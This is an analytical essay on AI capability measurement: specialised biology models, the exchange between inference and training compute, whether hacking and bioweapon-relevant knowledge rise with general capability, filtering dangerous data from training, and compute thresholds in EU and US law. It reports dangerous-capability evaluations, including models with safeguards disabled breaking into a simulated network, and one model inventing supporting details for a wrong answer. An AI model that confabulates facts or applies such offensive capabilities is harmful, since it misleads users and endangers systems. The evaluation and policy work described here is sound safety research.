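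Some specialised biology models used close to the training compute of general ones. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a genome model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives a figure of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a general model.

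The three figures differ by a factor of about three, but the models' abilities hardly overlap. Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and can write new stretches of DNA. ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein very different from any known one. Neither can answer a question in English, so both would fail almost every benchmark in a general capability index.

Better measurement would not solve this problem. Suppose a genome model scores 90 on a genome test and 0 on nine language tests, while a weak chatbot scores 0 on the genome test and 10 on each of the other nine. Both average 9. A reader learns nothing useful about either system from the tie, and weighting the tests differently would not help. The single scale itself therefore fails when it includes specialised models. An index can avoid the problem by covering only general-purpose models, but then it leaves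 out some of the most capable systems in biology.

General models have begun to do some of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the laboratory results do not measure what GPT-6.2 could do alone.

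OpenAI's result supports the idea that generally capable models can also do well in fields that once needed their own models. A model with a high general score might have some skill with proteins, but even great skill with proteins would not show how well a model writes or does mathematics.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A model can use extra inference compute to write out longer reasoning, or to produce many answers from which it or another program picks one. Within limits, this has the same effect on performance as more training. Two analyses from early 2025 estimate how much extra inference compute it takes to match a given increase in training compute.

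| Source | Increase in inference compute | Increase in training compute with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100- to 1,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |
| Ord | 10-fold | About 3- to 10-fold |

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, turns the exchange into a rule of thumb:

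$$\text{effective orders of magnitude} = \text{orders of training compute} + 0.7 \times \text{extra orders of inference compute}$$

Under this rule, using ten times as much inference compute has the same effect as using about five times as much training compute. Both analyses draw on a 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Both analyses also report limits. Pistillo and Villalobos write that performance usually stops improving after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase, except in mathematics and coding. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks whose answers can be checked and on tasks that take people a lot of time and methodical thought. He notes that many techniques plateau, but that AI companies were quickly finding ways to raise the plateau.

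An invented example shows what happens when the rate differs between tasks. Suppose that on tests of mathematics, science and factual recall, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 on all three with short answers, so one trained with 10²⁶ scores 60. The smaller model then gets 1,000 times as much inference compute. In mathematics, Ord's rule applies in full, so this increase of three orders of magnitude is equivalent to 2.1 orders of magnitude of training compute and adds 21 points. In science, only the first tenfold increase helps, adding 7 points. In factual recall, the extra inference compute adds no points.

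| Test | 10²⁴ FLOP, short answers | 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 times the inference | 10²⁶ FLOP, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 61 | 60 |
| Science | 40 | 47 | 60 |
| Recalling facts | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The smaller model now matches the larger one in mathematics, but it closes only about a third of the gap in science and none of the gap in factual recall. Someone who tested only mathematics would estimate its training compute at a hundred times the actual amount.

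DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 show a similar pattern. Caparelli Piochi notes that R1 matched o1's reported performance with only 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The match holds in mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, but not on SimpleQA, where *DeepSeek-R1* lists 30.1% for R1 and 47.0% for o1. Inference compute cannot be the whole explanation, since both models reason at length and may have learned from very different data.

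*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) provides the best evidence that factual recall gains little from longer reasoning. The researchers tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without web access, and varied how long the models reasoned. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. On questions that required several steps, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort.

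Longer reasoning often led to more false answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. In one case, it began by suggesting that an event was "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning can't supply a fact that can't be worked out from anything else, such as an obscure person's birthday, unless the model already stores it. Some reasoning still helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Gemini 2.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over 6 percentage points when its token limit went from 256 to 1,024, because the lower limit had cut its reasoning short. A search tool would change the result more fundamentally, since the model could look up a birthday it hadn't stored.

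How far extra compute at inference can substitute for training compute also depends on the model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that GPT-4o's score on AIME rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when it answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted. Separate attempts cannot build on each other, whereas R1 can notice a mistake and go back within a single attempt. On a wider set of competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

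R1's advantage comes from its training as well as its longer answers, and this kind of training can take little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving the same base model further training in reasoning. The science score rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest MATH problems from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. It also expects that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

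Training compute is therefore an unreliable measure of capability for models that reason at length, but a single scale may still work for them. In the invented example, giving the larger model the same 1,000-fold increase would raise its scores to 81, 67 and 60, and it would again lead the smaller model by 20 points on every test. A scale can thus rank models fairly if each has the same inference budget, although the ranking of real models may change with the budget because some make better use of extra computation.

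The amount of reasoning a model does before answering can affect its score as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8 27B 262 points without reasoning, 283 at low effort, 290 at medium and 303 at its highest setting, all with the same trained network. Its score without reasoning is about the same as that of an earlier Qwen model with reasoning, which has 261. A capability score for either model means little unless the tester states the reasoning setting.

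Developers can also use inference compute to train a model. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played go against itself with a long search before each move, then trained its network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network played better without searching and could guide the next round of searches. A language model that learns from its own long solutions gives better short answers in the same way, but a count of its training compute may leave out the inference compute used to produce those solutions.

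## Do dangerous capabilities rise with general capability?

AI safety policies concentrate on a few abilities: breaking into computer systems, helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, and doing AI research without human direction. Some people think these abilities are by-products of general skill, so a model that understands software well enough to repair it can also attack it, whatever its developer intended. Others think a model gets these abilities only from particular training, which its developer can choose to leave out.

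Across models, the dangerous abilities that researchers have tested mostly rise with general ones. Researchers have separated the two in a small model, keeping out almost all knowledge of dangerous biology without weakening its other abilities. But when the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from a large model's training, the model kept most of its hacking skill.

### Correlating dangerous knowledge with a general score

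The usual way to measure the connection comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. Their title is a name for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety, and they wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense.
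2. They calculated the first principal component, which accounted for 71% of the variance, and used it to give each model a general score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the general scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.
4. They repeated the third step with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Ren and colleagues gave models lower scores for answering more questions correctly, so their correlations with general capability are negative. The table reverses the sign to show how dangerous knowledge rose with general capability.

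| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

An ordinary capability test would give much the same figures. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. If n benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and a further test also correlates at r with each of them, its correlation with their sum is

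$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

If 12 benchmarks have an average pairwise correlation of 0.675, a typical thirteenth benchmark would have a correlation of 0.81 with the general score. WMDP's chemistry questions behave like that typical benchmark, and its biology and cybersecurity questions follow the general score a little more closely. Even at a correlation of 0.875, about 15% of pairs of models would rank in opposite orders on general capability and dangerous biology, if scores roughly follow a bell curve.

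Ren and colleagues conclude that models' potential for weaponization increases significantly as they become more capable. Their data support a narrower claim about knowledge, because WMDP doesn't test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work or carry out an attack. The correlations may also be higher than they would be among models of similar capability, because the models ranged from a Qwen with half a billion parameters to models with 70 billion or more. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models separated by years differ on almost any task. One of the 12 general benchmarks, MMLU, also overlaps with WMDP, since it has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security.

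Some later correlations of this kind weakened or disappeared when more models were included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied four benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave. In one, models read records of an agent's actions and judge which are unsafe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

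Wang and colleagues did not retest WMDP, and a correlation above 0.8 across 26 models is much less likely to be due to chance. The WMDP results therefore stand, but they cover only models from 2024 and earlier.

### Biology

Newer models show the same connection between dangerous and ordinary science. In the four-axis study of models and people, WMDP's biology and chemistry questions helped define the same axis as ordinary science tests. The best model answered 87.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 60.5% for experts in the field.

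The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own sets of biology and chemistry questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reported in 2025 that the best models had far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. AISI considers knowledge alone far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were improving rapidly in every field AISI tested and had also overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

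These results show that dangerous biological capabilities have risen with general capability, but not that they must. Developers train nearly all general models on much the same scientific literature, so collecting more text usually improves a model's knowledge of both harmless and dangerous biology. Specialised biology models, by contrast, can be very strong in biology with almost no general ability.

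### Hacking

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, except that a model must complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an estimate of 8 months made three months earlier. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months. At these rates, the horizon grows about 6-fold a year for hacking and 7-fold for software.

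Hacking and software skills could grow at similar rates because one is a by-product of the other or because developers work equally hard on both. The rate for hacking is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task because with more, they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Still, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

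Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 ahead by 2 to 3 months. By contrast, *The AI Security Landscape*, a statement from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes current models' hacking skill as continuing a longstanding trend.

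A clear jump above the cyber trend would show that hacking had separated from general capability only if the model's lead in hacking were clearly larger than its lead on general tests. A model may be 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking because it is 7 months ahead in everything.

Accounts of how Mythos Preview got its hacking skill also differ. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Beren Millidge suspects in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) that explicit reinforcement learning produced it. Anthropic's account deserves more weight because Anthropic knows how it trained the model, while Millidge is inferring from outside. But the account does not specify what counts as a security task. Finding memory errors, for example,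 is part of ordinary programming, and a model that practises it also learns something useful to an attacker.

Hacking ability can also improve much more suddenly than a general score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored only 6 points higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index.

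Long attacks magnify small differences in skill because a single failure can end them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will complete the attack 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% will complete it 72% of the time. A general index could therefore rank both models correctly and still give little indication that the better one can complete the attack.

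### Similar general scores, different hacking skill

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fits the by-product view less well. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skill and found a large gap.

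| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws, out of 41, exploited with the most severe result | 0 | 20 |

These figures come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Refusals do not explain the weaker results, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks and the testers had disabled the US models' safeguards.

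Kimi K3 also lagged far behind in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have overstated its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests distillation as another explanation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and a student model may learn little about hacking if its teacher's answers rarely cover it. But distillation usually passes on mathematical skill well, so it does not readily explain why Kimi K3 was weak in both hacking and mathematics.

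Hacking involves several abilities, which can develop at different speeds. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained network anyone can download), was about level with a four-month-old Claude model on short cyber tasks and with a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks.

Epoch AI finds a similar difference between exploiting a known software flaw and discovering a new one. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but its advantage in finding them is less certain. In May 2026, 21 organisations that used it recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so more searching may partly explain the increase. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

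### AI research

There is less evidence about AI systems' ability to do AI research, and it comes largely from software tasks. General capability scores predict METR's time horizon well, so skill at long software tasks, which make up much of an AI researcher's work, rises with general capability. This is partly because the general scores already include coding tests.

Anthropic used a general capability index in its risk evaluation of Mythos Preview, applying Epoch AI's method to a mix of internal and public benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Such an index can show whether models are improving faster than before, which might be a sign that AI is speeding up its own development, but it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

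Hong came closer to testing those abilities by trying six models on Epoch AI's own work. The models did not meet an employee's standard, but this does not show that research skill lags behind general capability.

### Removing a dangerous ability on purpose

Correlations describe the models that developers have chosen to build. Suppose four models learn from similar text, and their knowledge of a dangerous subject rises exactly in line with their general scores. The developer of the strongest model then trains a fifth in the same way but leaves the dangerous material out of the training text.

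| Model | General score | Dangerous-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 |
| 5, without the dangerous material | 80 | 25 |

The correlation is 1 across the first four models and 0.39 across all five. The perfect correlation showed only that all four developers had used similar material, not what would happen if one of them stopped using it.

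In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

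This is strong evidence that a developer can separate dangerous biological knowledge from general capability, at least in small models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it, because filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to apply them. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from related science, and an experiment on models of this size cannot rule that out.

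Moonshot also tried to reduce its model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them. Moonshot compared the result with a version trained with that material, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

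| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement in hacking over K3 despite the cuts. Without them, its score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. That fraction somewhat understates their effect, because scores bunch together near 100%, and the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Measured in log-odds, which allow for the bunching, the cuts removed about 27% of the gain.

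The released Kimi model also kept its coding skill, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot called it its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Comparing the model's general scores with and without the cuts to its hacking ability would show whether they weakened it in other areas.

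The results suggest that much hacking skill comes with coding skill, but the experiment was less clean than the one in biology. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The removal may also have missed some relevant material. A model that had never seen any of it might have lost much more than 9.5 points.

Biology may also depend more on particular facts than hacking does. Removing the texts that contain an obscure biological result from the training data can keep a model from learning it, unless the model can work the result out. Hacking draws more on ordinary programming skills, and a filter strict enough to remove those would damage the model's coding. AI research skills would probably be even harder to remove, because they are learned mostly from material on programming, mathematics and statistics.

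A direct test would be to filter hacking material out of the data from the start of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and compare the model's coding and hacking scores with those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If the hacking score fell sharply while the coding score held steady, Moonshot's cuts came too late or removed too little. If the hacking score barely fell, or both scores fell together, developers would probably be unable to separate the two abilities by filtering.

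## How well does training compute work as a legal trigger?

Most laws on advanced AI cover models whose training took more than a set number of operations, without first requiring tests for dangerous abilities. Developers of these models must assess and report risks. Training compute is a fairly good way to choose which large general-purpose models to examine first, but a poor basis for a final judgement of how dangerous a model is. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, while better methods let some capable models stay below it.

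### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, but they can't test its abilities until it does. For example, a company planning a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens knows that training will take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European Union's main threshold and below California's. The company can therefore find out its legal duties before it buys computing time.

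*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, lists further advantages. Every model needs compute, the amount is an objective number, and inspectors can check it afterwards. The largest training runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised chips, so they are hard to hide, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Legislators also don't have to agree on a test of danger, which matters because a larger model may have a harmful ability that nobody thought to test for.

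Being able to check training compute helps little if nobody does so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute.

### What the laws require

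| Rule | Training compute above | Further conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider can contest | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act, original | About 10²⁶ | Minimum compute cost of $100 million; also covered distilled models | Amended March 2026 |
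| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ | As in California | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Duty to report | Revoked 2025 |

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's higher compute threshold, has them. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks such as large-scale harm to public health or security. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model must match or exceed what those models can do.

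A provider can therefore contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the evidence must concern the model's capabilities. But the comparison assumes that models can be ranked by capability. If a model is among the best at biology and ordinary at everything else, its provider and the Commission could disagree about whether it matches the most advanced models, each citing real test results.

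The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The European Commission says it may consider evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can request a review of a designation after six months. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

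According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York adopted California's wording in March 2026 and dropped its own cost floor and its clause on distilled models. Companies now face one definition instead of two, but New York no longer has a provision aimed at models that inherit their abilities from a larger one. The $100 million cost floor would have excluded ever larger models as chips got cheaper, because the same money would buy more operations.

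President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, set a compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one. Evo 2, a genome model trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been well above that lower threshold. It is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and because it can't generate language, it probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model under EU law either.

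### Has the EU changed its threshold?

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

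EU legislators amended the Act in May 2026, mostly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed the 10²⁵ threshold as still in force in September 2026, and the Commission appears not to have changed it since.

### How many models are above each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025. For the EU's lower threshold of 10²³, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a 2025 count by Epoch AI of at least 201 models above it and another 126 possibly above it. All these totals must be higher by now.

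To forecast the counts, Kumar and Manning worked from the compute available:

1. They projected that the compute used for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a historical rate of 6.3 and a more cautious forecast of 3.4, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training public models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after.
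3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within one order of magnitude of the largest.
4. They filled each size range with models until its share of the compute ran out.

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
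| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI, cited by Maldonado, projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures would give between 56 and 106 models at the end of 2028, depending on whether each figure refers to the start or the end of its year. Both numbers fall within Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is only mild support, because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's records of past models.

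The laws will not cover exactly the models counted in either forecast. Kumar and Manning note that EU rules don't apply to a model released only in China and may not apply to some image and video generators. The forecasts also leave out companies that may acquire duties by modifying someone else's model.

Raising the compute threshold tenfold would help for only about a year and a half, because the largest models' training compute is growing four- to five-fold a year. Epoch AI's projection is consistent with this. If about 30 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, as it projects, that threshold will cover as many models as the 10²⁵ threshold did less than two years earlier.

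Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If a rule covered every model within one order of magnitude of that run, they expect it would catch 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change between 2025 and 2028. Regulators could plan their staffing around that. But one company's training run would change another company's duties. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered. Once a rival trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an identical new model would not be covered, though it would be no less dangerous.

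### An example with 100 models

Suppose developers release 100 models and 10 of them are dangerous. Most of the dangerous ones took a lot of compute to train, but one is a distilled model and another is a small biology model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Below 10²⁴ | 40 | 1 | 39 |

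If every model above the line has the full set of duties, a lower line misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones.

| Line | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10²⁵ | 30 | 2 | 22 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 1 | 51 |
| None, all covered | 100 | 0 | 90 |

People who accept every number in the table can still prefer different thresholds, depending on how many harmless models they would burden to catch one dangerous one. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ catches three more dangerous models and burdens 17 more harmless ones, or about six harmless models for each dangerous one. The next step down catches one more dangerous model and burdens 29 more harmless ones. A legislator who thinks missing a dangerous model is as bad as burdening ten harmless ones should choose 10²⁵. A legislator who sets that number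 at three should choose 10²⁶, and one who sets it at 100 should cover every model.

Now suppose that crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to have its model tested, and that the full duties apply if the model fails. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous models fail the test, as do 10% of harmless ones. On average, the results would be as follows.

| Line for testing | Models tested | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models with full duties |
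|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 30 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| None, all tested | 100 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The test misses a few dangerous models at any threshold, but it makes a lower threshold practical. Testing every model above 10²⁴ misses 1.9 dangerous models, compared with 2 when full duties apply to every model above 10²⁵, and it puts full duties on 5 harmless models instead of 22. However, 51 developers of harmless models have to pay for a test, so the advantage depends on tests costing much less than the full duties.

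California adds a revenue condition to its compute threshold, although a company's revenue indicates little about how dangerous its models are. If small companies made three of the ten models above 10²⁶, two of them dangerous, the strictest duties would cover only seven models. The number of harmless models burdened would fall from five to four, and the number of dangerous ones missed would rise from five to seven. There are good reasons to spare small companies, but they have to be weighed against missing two more dangerous models.

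The EU has a second test for models on either side of the line. Successful challenges by providers would reduce the number of harmless models covered from 22, and the Commission could designate the two dangerous models that the line missed. But somebody would first have to notice those two, which is hard when nobody has to report on models so far below the line.

### Should the line go up or down?

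Maldonado objects that lawmakers set the 10²⁶ threshold to capture a handful of systems and that it will soon capture a couple of hundred. That is a problem if the aim is to watch only the leading models, but not if the aim is to watch every model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, however many there are.

If a threshold is meant to cover models with a given capability, it should fall over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in two and a half years, so a developer could reach it while staying below California's threshold. A rule for the most advanced models needs a rising threshold, because the leading developers keep using more compute.

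The AI Act contains elements of both. It defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But *Article 51* lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend it, and better algorithms favour lowering it if the dangerous level of ability stays the same. A change in either direction would make one kind of error rarer and the other more common, as in the example. The Commission has to decide which models it wants to cover before it can choose a number.

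### A filter or a verdict

In the best-known defence of compute thresholds, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is the most suitable measure available for a first filter, but that it should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view. It recommends that crossing the threshold lead to closer examination, and that legislators provide a way to update the threshold.

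Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, published the main criticism in the same year. In Ansari's summary, Hooker calls the thresholds shortsighted because they leave out what developers can achieve with inference compute and depend on a stable relation between training compute and capability. Hooker argues that this relation is neither stable nor monotonic, so a model trained with more compute may be less risky than one trained with less.

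Hooker's objection shows that training compute can't settle whether a model is dangerous. Compute can still serve as a first filter, even with many exceptions, provided that few dangerous models fall below the threshold. The older chat models that Ren and colleagues studied provide some evidence that this condition holds, since their knowledge of dangerous biology rose closely with training compute. But those models predate long reasoning and large-scale distillation, which have weakened that relationship, and none was a specialised biology model.

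Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind updated the criticism in 2025. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so counting the rest made little difference. By 2025, the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Developers were also using a lot of compute on reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the usual totals leave that compute out.

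Whether a model is covered can now depend on which compute the law counts. The EU AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, while the 2023 US order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. At the same ratio, including it would bring a model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining to about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

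The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers don't think revising the compute threshold would be enough, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute adds to capability or how the kinds interact. They still consider compute useful for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, since they expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most. They recommend combining it with evaluations, and also suggest regulating applications or whole companies.

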